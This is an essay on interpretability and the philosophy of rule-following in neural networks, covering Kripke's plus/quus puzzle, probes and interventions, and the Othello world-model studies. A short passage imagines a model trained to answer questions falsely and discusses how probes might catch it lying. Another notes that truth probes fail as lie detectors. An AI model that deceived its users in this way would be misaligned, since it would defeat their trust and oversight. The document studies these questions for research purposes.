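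A commentator might find a maxim that fits most of AlphaZero's choices, such as "keep both bishops when the position is open". To show that AlphaZero follows the maxim, a researcher would have to find something inside it that, when altered, changes those choices together and leaves its other moves mostly the same. The network may well contain some structures like this. If none of them underlies this maxim, AlphaZero only conforms to it, as a cyclist conforms to the equations that describe how she balances.

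A system can do a task well even when no rule is shorter than the process it uses. A few frequencies explain all 12,769 sums, but the shortest accurate explanation of a chess move may be the search itself. By the test, such a system has a procedure for finding good moves but no rule that picks them out. Budding also allows that a structure inside a network could guide its behaviour but be impossible to describe in terms of meanings, even in principle. An investigator could then establish that a group of responses has a common cause without being able to say what rule that cause embodies.

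### Tacit rules in large language models

Davies himself concluded that networks of the type he considered could not have tacit knowledge. These networks represent a word as a pattern spread over many units, and the pattern varies with context. For example, "coffee" produces somewhat different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee have no physical property in common, nothing guarantees that they activate the same mechanism.

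Budding replies that this condition is too strict for language models. They represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, which she thinks is enough to send related inputs through shared processing. Her case is even stronger for repeated tokens, because current language models start with the same list of numbers for a token wherever it occurs, and only the later layers adjust it to the context. Davies's worry remains for those later layers and for paraphrases that use different words. Similar inputs can still take different routes through a network, and Budding acknowledges that it is difficult to confirm that the routes are identical. Evidence for a common cause therefore has to come from interventions.

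Her main evidence is a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues of how language models recall facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They corrupted a model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Some groups of neurons in the middle layers were especially important. The researchers then altered the weights there so that the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The change carried over to paraphrases and related questions. If the model had stored each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately, changing one should have left the others unchanged.

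A memorised fact can therefore pass the test without a general rule behind it. The location of the Eiffel Tower does not follow from the location of the Brandenburg Gate, so the two facts must be listed separately. But one state may still underlie the answers to every way of asking where the Eiffel Tower is. Evans's short theory also has to list the meanings of words one by one, although it derives the meanings of sentences from them.

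Budding calls the evidence preliminary. One reason for caution is that Meng and colleagues calculated their edit to produce the new answer. Its success shows that the chosen weights can control a family of answers, but not that the model had been using those weights to store the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that the layers where restoring activations mattered most were not reliably the best ones to edit.

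In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized language models represent a number by its position on several circles and its overall size, which together form a helix. Intervening on this representation affected the models' sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining angles, much as in the 2023 account of the small network. Nobody designed these models for arithmetic, so a similar procedure can evidently arise in a network that learns many other things.

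*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, published at a 2025 conference) describes neurons that respond to limited patterns, such as a result within a certain range or a number with a certain remainder, and add support for answers that fit. No single neuron determines the sum, but the correct answer tends to get the most support. When the researchers disabled the neurons for the patterns present in a question, accuracy fell further than when they disabled the same number of neurons for other patterns. This is another example of Evans's second row, with many small, overlapping families instead of ten neat ones. The part of Claude 3.5 Haiku that combines a final 6 with a final 9, and helps with both sums and publication dates, is of the same type.

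The two studies need not conflict, because angles may describe the general form of a computation that many specialised neurons carry out together. Either way, asking whether the model follows the rule of addition is too coarse for the test. Neurons that respond to ranges and remainders can produce correct sums for the numbers a model is commonly given but fail on much longer ones. An investigator who credited the model with the general rule would not expect those failures.

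Removal is also harder to interpret in a large model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reported that when one layer of a language model was disabled, later layers sometimes partly compensated. An ability can therefore survive the removal of the mechanism that normally produces it, and an investigator who checked only whether the ability was lost would wrongly conclude that the mechanism had played no part. Revision is often the better test in such cases. If changing one state changes a whole family of answers as a proposed rule predicts, backup mechanisms are a less likely explanation than when the answers stay the same.

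## Which rule a network follows and what counts as its mistake

The Evans and Davies test can show that one mechanism produces a whole family of a network's answers. But a rule also determines which answers are right, including in cases nobody has tried yet. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that it is surprisingly hard to find any fact about a person that determines this, and he thought the same was true of machines.

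### Plus and quus

Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. When she meets the problem 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic says that if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she should now answer 5. Most people have added numbers larger than 57, but everyone has some limit they have never passed, and the sceptic can define quus to differ from plus only beyond that limit.

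The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which 125 is correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic accepts. It is also the right answer to the question "68 + 57 = ?", but only if "+" means addition, and the sceptic asks what makes it mean that. He allows the speaker a perfect memory of everything she has ever done or thought. Any fact she cites must make it true that she meant plus rather than quus, and it must show why she *should* answer 125, not just predict that she will.

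Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion wild and certainly false. He argues that if it is false, some fact must rule it out, but among the candidates he considers, he finds none that does.

### What a network would answer

Suppose researchers train a network only on sums of numbers from 0 to 56. There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 of these, and the network learns to get them all right. It reads and writes numbers digit by digit, so it can also take "68 + 57" as input. At least three rules fit everything in its training:

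| Rule | 56 and 56 | 68 and 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 112 | 125 |
| Quus | 112 | 5 |
| Addition modulo 113 | 112 | 12 |

Nanda and colleagues' small transformer learned the last rule, which agrees with ordinary addition on all 3,249 sums because none of them is greater than 112. So at least one rival to addition is a rule that a real network has followed, not just one that a philosopher made up.

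The network's weights determine what answer it would give to 68 + 57, but two networks trained the same way from different random starting weights might well give different answers.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) ran such a test in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, giving models additions with more digits than any in their training. All the models were nearly perfect up to the trained length, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. The researchers also examined six methods from the literature for steering models towards the general rule. Many moved the collapse to longer additions, but none eliminated it.

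Barman and colleagues compare a model's training data with the past answers of Kripke's adder, and say that the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse. The results show what the models do with long numbers, but it is harder to say whether a model has the rule for addition and can't carry it out on long numbers, or has a rule that only ever covered short ones. Barman and colleagues favour the second, because they would expect a system that had learned addition to get gradually worse as it ran short of memory or precision.

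That inference is reasonable, but scores alone are weak evidence either way. The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* discusses an experiment in which o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69.2% right when one number had six digits and the other eight. Teachers don't give nine-year-olds problems that large, and people make mistakes on them too. To decide whether a child has learned to multiply, a teacher looks at the child's working and overlooks a slip if the method is right. Judging a network this way requires already knowing which of its steps are slips.

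### When a machine is at fault

One natural reply to the sceptic is dispositionalism, which holds that a speaker means plus because she is disposed to answer with the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this view has trouble with mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions determine what he means, then he means a function without carrying, and 28 is the correct value of that function. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong, but his dispositions alone don't justify this. The same problem arises for a network that never carries, because its weights lead to 28 just as reliably as another network's weights lead to 38.

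The philosopher Jared Warren tries to repair the theory by counting only the answers people give in normal situations, when they are sober, rested and clear-headed. Critics reply that someone who meant a function like quus might also consistently answer with the sum in those situations, by mistake. For a network, "normal" could mean that the hardware works and nobody has tampered with the input. But someone still has to decide whether an input unlike anything in training is normal, and that decision determines whether the answer to 68 + 57 counts for or against a proposed rule.

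Another difficulty for dispositionalism is that nobody has any disposition to add two numbers that are too long to read in a lifetime. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass is disposed to break on a distant planet even though we can't get it there. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass would be the same glass there, whereas a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. Researchers can sometimes run a network, with its weights unchanged, on longer inputs than it had in training, so its dispositions may extend further than Smith's. In Barman and colleagues' tests, however, the dispositions on longer inputs did not match addition.

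Kripke discussed machines in a long footnote to his book and in a 1984 lecture. Wittgenstein had remarked, in a passage that Gandon discusses, that we talk as if all of a machine's movements were in it from the start, and forget that its parts can bend, break off or melt. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) reports three points from Kripke's lecture.

Real machines have limited memory. Kripke showed that a machine with this limit can still add numbers of any size, since it works along the digits and remembers only the carry, but that it cannot multiply numbers of any size. Real machines also break down, so no physical machine will run a multiplication program correctly forever, even though the abstract program gives the product of any two numbers. Burgess invents "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous *N* and zero for the rest. No machine will ever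 receive a number as large as *N*, so its outputs will always fit nultiplication as well as multiplication.

Kripke's main point is that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on which program it is meant to run. We therefore can't explain why a machine counts as multiplying by saying that it would always give the product if it never malfunctioned. A jammed gear is a fault under one program, but an odder program could require the gear to jam.

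A reader's comment on Feser's *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012) gives the example of a pocket calculator that shows "Error" when a result is too large. It could be described as adding within a limited range, or as perfectly computing a function whose value is "Error" for large numbers. Another reader, a former programmer, objects that anyone who examined the circuits could tell an adding machine from a quadding one. As with Carnap's robot, examining the construction does reveal answers that nobody has asked for yet. But both descriptions of the calculator imply the same outputs, and they differ only in whether "Error" counts as a failure.

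In practice, people ask what the designer wanted. Kripke says that we overlook the problem because engineers build computers to run particular programs. Feser points out that having to ask the engineer confirms that the machine's physical properties don't settle which program it runs. Some philosophers think Kripke's argument fails. *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, for example, holds that the standard account of physical computation can answer it without circularity. But nobody chose the program that a trained network runs, whoever is right about machines in general.

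Engineers did choose how the chips should work, so they can say when a chip is faulty. If a damaged memory cell changes a weight and the network then answers 5, the hardware caused the error. But the network can also answer 5 when the hardware works perfectly, and then it has done exactly the arithmetic its weights require. Dewhurst (2020) argues in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* that everything people call miscomputation is either a hardware problem or a programming error. A 5 from working hardware fits neither description well, unless choosing the training data counts as programming. Tucker (2018) holds that miscomputation is a special kind of malfunction, different from what happens when a battery dies, and that a theory of computation must explain how it is possible. On that view, we still have to say what the network was supposed to compute.

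### Where a standard could come from

Training provides one standard, because it compares each output with a target. The target does not depend on what the network does, which is why the network's early outputs count as errors. But targets exist only for the examples used in training, so there is none for 68 + 57. Saying that the target would have been 125 assumes that the rule is addition. Barman and colleagues consider whether the training objective might extend to new cases by itself, as a disposition does, but reply that nothing entitles us to assume that new cases will resemble the old ones. A language model's targets can also be false, because each target is whatever token came next in the text. When a writer wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" counts as the right output.

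The standard for what counts as a mistake by part of a network might instead come from the job that part did in training. Burgess notes that "function" can mean what a thing does or what it is for. An artificial heart is for pumping blood because its inventor meant it to pump, but Burgess doubts that evolution, which has no intentions, can give a natural heart a purpose. Ruth Millikan and other defenders of teleological theories reply that a heart has the function of pumping because earlier hearts were passed on because they pumped. A heart that has stopped still has that function, so it can malfunction. Similarly, many of a network's weights have their present values because moving them toward those values reduced the loss. This standard can apply to a single direction inside a network.

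However, a system's history may not determine which rule it follows. Jeff Buechner, whose account of Kripke's lecture Feser follows, argues that for any program natural selection might have given us, another would have had equal survival value. In the invented network, plus and quus reduce the loss by the same amount because they give the same answers throughout training. A defender can answer that no part of the network acquired the job of checking for numbers above 56, which counts against quus, but no part acquired the job of adding such numbers either.

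Teleological theorists also disagree about which part of the history matters. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies but may be pellets thrown by an experimenter. Millikan holds that the frog's internal signal is about food, because snapping helped its ancestors only when they caught food. Karen Neander holds that it is about small, dark, moving things, because the frog's visual system evolved to detect them. When the frog sees a pellet, the signal is therefore mistaken on Millikan's view but accurate on Neander's.

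The developers' intentions do cover 68 + 57. If they wanted a network that adds, 5 and 12 are both wrong, and the developers know what to repair. Engineers normally talk about faults this way. But people are then applying the rule to the network, so two networks with identical weights could be subject to different rules. Developers' intentions also don't help with most of what is inside a language model, because nobody intended anything for the direction that became active on Arabic script. The sceptic can also ask what makes it true that the developers intended plus and not quus.

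Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, appeals to the community's judgment. We may say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases, and if his wrong answers at least look like attempts at our procedure. A network that answered 115 to 68 + 57 would seem to have forgotten to carry, while one that answered 5 would seem to be doing something else. On this view, a language model's use of "plus" is correct or incorrect by the standards of the people whose text it learned from. This gives definite answers where the model uses public words, but it is less clear what to say about procedure, because a network that adds by combining angles can get thousands of sums right without working as we do. If it answered 12 to 68 + 57, the answer would look bizarre to us even though the network had used the same method as for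 56 + 56.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026), like Brandom, ties rule-following to a practice of correction and justification, and concludes that a machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule. Barman and colleagues add that a speaker is answerable to a practice that continues, while a model in a test is judged only against a fixed record of past judgements. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) argues that the reward for completing a task supplied the practice for its trained agents, which developed signals to coordinate with one another. But a reward, like a training target, covers only the situations that arose. A community's practice is finite too, so the sceptic can raise the same question about the whole community that he raised about one speaker. That practice also offers little guidance on directions inside a network, because hardly any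 speakers know about them.

The remaining candidate is the simplest accurate description of the mechanism. David Lewis answered Kripke that adding large numbers, unlike quadding them, is going on in the same way as before, because quus is "worse by a disjunction". Critics doubt that any objective notion of naturalness covers mathematical functions, and they object that speakers know what they mean without comparing hypotheses for simplicity. The second criticism hardly matters for networks, because nobody expects a network to know its own rule in that way. An investigator can also search a network for the disjunction. A network that computed quus would need a mechanism that switched the output to 5 when a number was too large, and the search might show that there is none.

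This standard depends on the network's own workings, and it can give surprising results. If the network adds on circles in such a way that it returns to zero at 113, the simplest description is addition modulo 113, and 12 is its correct answer. But it is hard to decide how much detail a description should leave out. A complete description of the weights fits every output, so under it the network never makes a mistake. A shorter one treats some outputs as mistakes. "Adds, but fails on long numbers" and "adds numbers of up to ten digits" could describe the same model, and only the first counts its failures on long numbers as mistakes.

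Primitivists instead answer Kripke that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state, which nobody can explain in other terms. If they are right, none of these standards could define which rule a network follows, though some might still be evidence of it. But an investigator who accepts primitivism still needs a way to recognise that state in a network.

### A husky in the snow

In "Why Should I Trust You?" (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier on twenty photographs to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to output "wolf" whenever there was snow, or just a light background at the bottom of the picture. Suppose it receives a photograph of a husky in the snow and labels it "wolf".

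| Standard | Is "wolf" a mistake? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Undecided | The training photographs included no husky in snow |
| Function acquired in training | Disputed | Responding to snow reduced the loss, but only because the snow came with wolves |
| Intentions of Ribeiro and colleagues | No | They wanted a classifier that relied on snow |
| Intentions of a developer who wanted to sort animals | Yes | The animal is a husky |
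| Practice of English speakers | Yes | Competent speakers would call it a husky |
| Simplest description of the mechanism | No | The classifier answers "wolf" to snow, and there is snow |

The two rows about intentions concern the same weights and output. Ribeiro and colleagues made a bad classifier on purpose, to test whether people would notice its flaw when shown which parts of a photograph had influenced its answer. Someone who had collected the same photographs carelessly would have got the same classifier and called its answer a mistake.

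The row about function has two possible answers, as the case of the frog does. By Neander's reasoning, the classifier's snow-sensitive part worked correctly, but by Millikan's it failed, because responding to snow had helped only when a wolf was present. Even the answer in the last row depends on which rule we attribute to the classifier. If it answers "wolf" to a husky on pale sand, it makes a mistake under the rule "answer 'wolf' if there is snow", but not under the rule "answer 'wolf' if the bottom of the picture is light". The second rule fits the classifier's behaviour better, so an investigator who relies on its mechanism should prefer that rule.

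Correct answers raise the same issue. The classifier labels a wolf in the snow "wolf", as an English speaker would, but it would give an empty snowfield the same label. Users who hear only that it sometimes mistakes huskies for wolves may assume that it sorts animals and makes occasional errors. They can predict which photographs it will get wrong if they are told that it responds to pale backgrounds.

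The classifier made a mistake by the rule its users care about, which is reason enough not to use it, but it would be misleading to say without qualification that it made a mistake by its own rule. It is less clear whether the snow-sensitive part represents wolves. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding requires that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. If she is right, the part represents wolves only by a standard that counts its response to the husky as an error.

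## When an internal state represents a feature

Harding proposes three conditions for representation, one of which is that a state must be able to misrepresent. The conditions are rules for using the word "represents", and each comes with a test that a researcher can run on a network. Such tests could help avoid a circular definition, in which a feature is whatever a network represents and a network represents whatever it has a feature for.

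### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a network at one of its layers. The layers up to that point turn each input *s* into a list of activations *h*(*s*), and the later layers turn *h*(*s*) into an output. A task *D* is a set of inputs together with a way of scoring the outputs. The activations for the inputs in *D* represent a property *Z* if they meet these conditions:

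- **Information.** The activations carry information about *Z*.
- **Use.** The network uses that information to perform *D*.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations for an input in *D* could, at least in principle, misrepresent *Z*.

Philosophers of cognitive science widely accept conditions like these. Harding calls them building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. The last condition uses the word "misrepresent", so the list would be circular without the tests.

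She illustrates the tests with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Suppose BERT is classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that it treated "waltzes" as a verb.

To test for Information, the researcher trains a probe to predict the word's part of speech from the activations. A linear probe computes

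*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

where *W* is a table of weights with one row for each label, and *b* is a list of constants. Each row gives its label a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The activations meet the condition if the probe's average loss on new inputs is low enough. Harding justifies this by information theory, which measures the information that activations carry about *Z* as

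*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

Here *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* before anyone looks at the activations, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. No probe's expected loss can be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so the activations must carry at least *H*(*Z*) minus that loss in information about *Z*. For example, if nouns and verbs were the only labels and were equally common, *H*(*Z*) would be 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits would then show that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

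To test for Use, the researcher reduces this information and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows how the later layers read the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The intervention has to make every plausible probe for *Z* less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. She suggests counting only small probes as plausible, and perhaps only linear ones.

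In a revised version of the paper, Harding adds that the output must get worse "in an expected way", and borrows an example from a referee. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at a probability of 99% and "are" at 1%. If a state represents whether the subject is singular, blurring that state should move both probabilities towards 50%. The model would also do worse if it switched to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", but this would not be evidence that the state had represented grammatical number.

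To test for Misrepresentation, the researcher changes the activations so that the outputs of plausible probes move towards the *correct* label, again without disturbing other properties. If BERT then assigns a higher probability that the sentence about waltzes is grammatical, the original activations misrepresented "waltzes". The researcher's chosen task determines which label is correct, so Harding does not have to decide where a network's own standard of correctness might come from.

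These tests avoid the circularity because the researcher doesn't need to know already what the state represents. But "represents" is still vague at the boundary, as Karl's word "Mensch" was, because someone has to decide how low the probe's loss must be, how many probes to try and how much the output must change. Harding thinks these thresholds depend on what one wants to explain.

### Yetman's four conditions

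Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a similar list without a condition on error. An internal state *R* of a system represents a feature *z* if:

- **Information.** *R* carries information about *z*.
- **Exploitability.** The system can exploit that information.
- **Behaviour.** Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in relation to *z*.
- **Role.** *R* plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

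A map of Toronto meets all four conditions for someone who uses it to find their way around. It doesn't meet Exploitability for someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing its owner does depends on that information. "Robustly" means that small changes in circumstances would not disrupt the behaviour.

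Yetman claims only that the four conditions are jointly sufficient, so a state that fails one of them might still represent something. Comparing the two lists case by case requires treating both as stricter than they were meant to be.

They disagree about systems that reliably fail. Someone who always holds the map upside down will reliably get lost, but Yetman says that this person still has a map. Imagine, similarly, a model that developers have trained to answer every yes-or-no question falsely. One of its states tracks the right answer, and the later layers reverse it. By Yetman's conditions the state represents the right answer, because the model's behaviour depends on it robustly. By Harding's, the verdict depends on the task:

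| Task | Score with the state intact | Score with the state blurred | Does the state meet Use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer truthfully | 0% | About 50% | No |
| Answer falsely | 100% | About 50% | Yes |

A researcher who wanted to catch such a model lying would have to choose the second task, which is the one its training rewarded.

Harding and Yetman also disagree about states with a narrow use. Suppose a state affects the choice of verb in one test set and nothing else. Harding can say that it represents grammatical number relative to that test set. Yetman objects that representation would then explain too little. For example, having a map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. But Yetman also accepts that there is no universal standard for how robust the use must be, so the two accounts differ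 here mostly in emphasis.

The lists differ most openly over a state that could not be wrong, which could meet Yetman's conditions but not Harding's. Yetman rejects her condition because a representation can be inaccurate and still lead to success. A map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and gets everything else wrong serves a driver who stays on the highways perfectly well. This is a problem for Harding's test, since correcting the side streets would not improve the driver's journeys, but less of a problem for the condition itself, which requires only that the map *could* be wrong, and this map is wrong about most of the city.

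Almost any state in a network could also be wrong. A researcher can usually overwrite a state with the value it would have for some other input, and the later layers will process it as usual. If these errors count, nearly every state that meets Use will also meet Misrepresentation. Harding's condition excludes more states if only errors that arise in normal operation count.

### What a successful probe leaves open

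A probe learns from labelled examples, so its success may be due to its own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this and tried it on ELMo, a 2018 language model. Their probes assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech labels.

For comparison they made up a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random, and the word kept its label in every sentence. Grammar is no help in predicting these labels. A probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

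| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it was far better at memorising random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had already separated nouns from verbs. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was 26.0 and 31.4 respectively. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because it makes it easier to tell which word is present.

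Critics have questioned whether the control task is a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a pure memoriser is the best model for it, which makes it unlike any task in natural language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on the control task must come from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. One reason to doubt the assumption is that the random label depends only on the word, so any activations that identify the word also carry information about its label.

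*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces selectivity with the number of bits needed to encode the labels for someone who already has the activations. The encoding takes more bits when predicting the labels requires a complicated probe or a lot of training data.

Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to whatever a probe might be exploiting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting their position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes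 scored higher than the control probes by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Even a selective probe may have picked up a property that merely accompanies the one of interest. For example, Yetman reports that when Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes for truth on negated versions of the original statements, the probes' accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably picked up a property that accompanied truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones. Yetman replies, correctly, that the activations still carried information about truth, if only indirectly. But a probe that depends on such an indirect link can't be relied on as a lie detector for new kinds of statement.

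Even a probe that tracks exactly the right property tests only for Information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites work showing that models can encode grammatical properties that their training task does not require. The paper also describes a parallel in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object.

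### How an intervention can mislead

Interventions meant to test whether a network uses the information can suggest that it does when it doesn't. In one of Harding's examples, BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher then obscures the information in BERT's activations about which nouns are singular, and BERT gives the two verbs about equal probability. This doesn't establish that BERT was using that information, because the same activations may also carry the grammatical structure of the sentence. The change may have disrupted that structure, so that BERT can no longer match the verb to the right noun.

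A probe for grammatical structure would reveal the damage, but researchers can't train a probe for every property. Harding recommends testing many properties, since probes take little compute to train, and keeping the change to the activations as small as possible. Researchers can also compare the side effects of this change with those of random changes of the same size. If none of these methods can separate two properties, she allows that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

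An intervention can also push activations to values they never take in normal use. Later layers may then behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the property, and the effect can build up from layer to layer. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment may have this problem, because the researchers held a unit far above its normal maximum. The model's answers were too relevant to the bridge to be explained by disruption alone, but they are weaker evidence of what the unit does at ordinary levels.

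Interventions can also miss real use. In one common method, researchers train a linear probe, remove the directions it relies on, and repeat this on what is left until no linear probe succeeds. A nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property, so if the removal doesn't change the network's output, later layers may still be reading the property nonlinearly.

Backup mechanisms, as in the Hydra effect, can also hide a model's real use of an internal state. Yetman points out that a researcher can rerun the model on the same input as often as needed. The researcher can therefore disable each of the two suspected causes separately, and then both together.

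### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player board game played on an 8×8 grid. The game starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and players take turns placing discs. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The state of a tile therefore depends on the whole history of the game. For example, a disc placed on E6 as white may have changed colour several times since.

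Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "E3, D6". The model had eight layers with 512 activations each. Its training data included neither the rules nor a picture of the board, and its only task was to predict a legal next move. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before training.

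To test whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This copy predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on ordinary games. It can't have memorised the games that begin with C5, but they point out that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some positions from those games may have appeared in training.

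The network can be put through Harding's three conditions, with the state of each tile as the property.

**Information.** The probes had to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Their lowest error rates at any layer were as follows:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

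A probe that always answered "empty" would have been wrong about 47% of the time. Probes on an untrained network did better than that because even an untrained network preserves some information about the moves. The relevant comparison is between the untrained network's 25.4% error rate and the trained network's 1.7%. Both used nonlinear probes of the same design, so the probe's own ability to learn can't explain the difference. The trained network meets the condition, provided nonlinear probes are acceptable.

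**Use.** Li and colleagues then edited the activations so that the probe would read a different board. Suppose the probe reads board *B*, and the researchers want it to read *B*′, which is the same except that the disc on E6 is black instead of white. They repeatedly adjusted the activations **x** by the rule

**x**′ = **x** − α ∂*L*(*p*(**x**), *B*′)/∂**x**

where *p*(**x**) is the probe's reading, *L* is its loss when the right answer is *B*′, and α sets the size of each step. This is the same procedure that trains a network, except that it changes the activations and leaves the weights alone. They made the edit at one layer and repeated it at every later layer, because later layers also draw on unedited information from earlier in the game.

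Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. The edits shifted the network's predictions towards the moves that would be legal on *B*′, so the network meets Use. This is stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy would be, because the rules determine which moves should appear and disappear after each edit. It is also some evidence against side effects. Legal moves depend on lines of discs across the board, so an edit that scrambled the neighbouring tiles would be unlikely to produce the right list.

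**Misrepresentation.** After the edit, the activations represent a black disc on E6, although the moves played put a white one there. The later layers treat the false board as they would a real one. This fits Harding's description of an incorrect representation, which leads later layers to process an input as if it had a label it doesn't have. So the state can misrepresent, at least if errors introduced by a researcher count.

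A researcher could look for errors that arise without tampering in the network trained on championship games, whose top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. The researcher would look for cases in which the probe decoded the wrong board just before an illegal prediction, edit the network's internal state so that the probe decoded the correct board, and check whether the network then predicted a legal move. If it did, the network would have misrepresented the board during an ordinary game.

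### Mine and yours instead of black and white

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) concluded that Li and colleagues' network does store the board along directions. Its linear probes succeeded by classifying each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. Earlier linear probes with different labels had failed on the same network, which had seemed to show that it did not store the board this way.

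In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the accuracy of linear probes with the new labels rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% in the last three. The paper explains that these labels suit the task because a move's legality depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. A network that tracks this can use one rule on every turn, while one that tracks colours would need to apply the rule differently for Black and White.

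Simple algebra shows why a linear probe can read one set of labels and not the other. Suppose the network has one direction for whose disc is on an occupied tile, with the value *r* = 1 for "mine" and *r* = −1 for "yours". Suppose it has another for whose turn it is, with *t* = 1 for Black and *t* = −1 for White. The disc is black when *r* and *t* are equal, and white when they differ. A linear probe for "black" would need numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that make *ar* + *bt* + *c* positive in the first case and negative in the second:

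- When *r* and *t* are equal, the expression is either *a* + *b* + *c* or −*a* − *b* + *c*. Both must be positive, so their sum, 2*c*, must be positive.
- When they differ, it is either *a* − *b* + *c* or −*a* + *b* + *c*. Both must be negative, so their sum, also 2*c*, must be negative.

No number *c* can do both. A nonlinear probe can combine *r* and *t* in other ways, which would explain how Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes recovered the colours.

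The edits could not have revealed the difference, because turning a white disc black while the same player is about to move also turns "mine" into "yours" or the reverse. An edit that works under one description therefore works under the other. In the 2023 follow-up, adding a single vector to the activations at each layer flipped tiles between "mine" and "yours", and the network's predictions again fitted the altered board. Telling the two contents apart requires comparing positions with the same colours but a different player to move.

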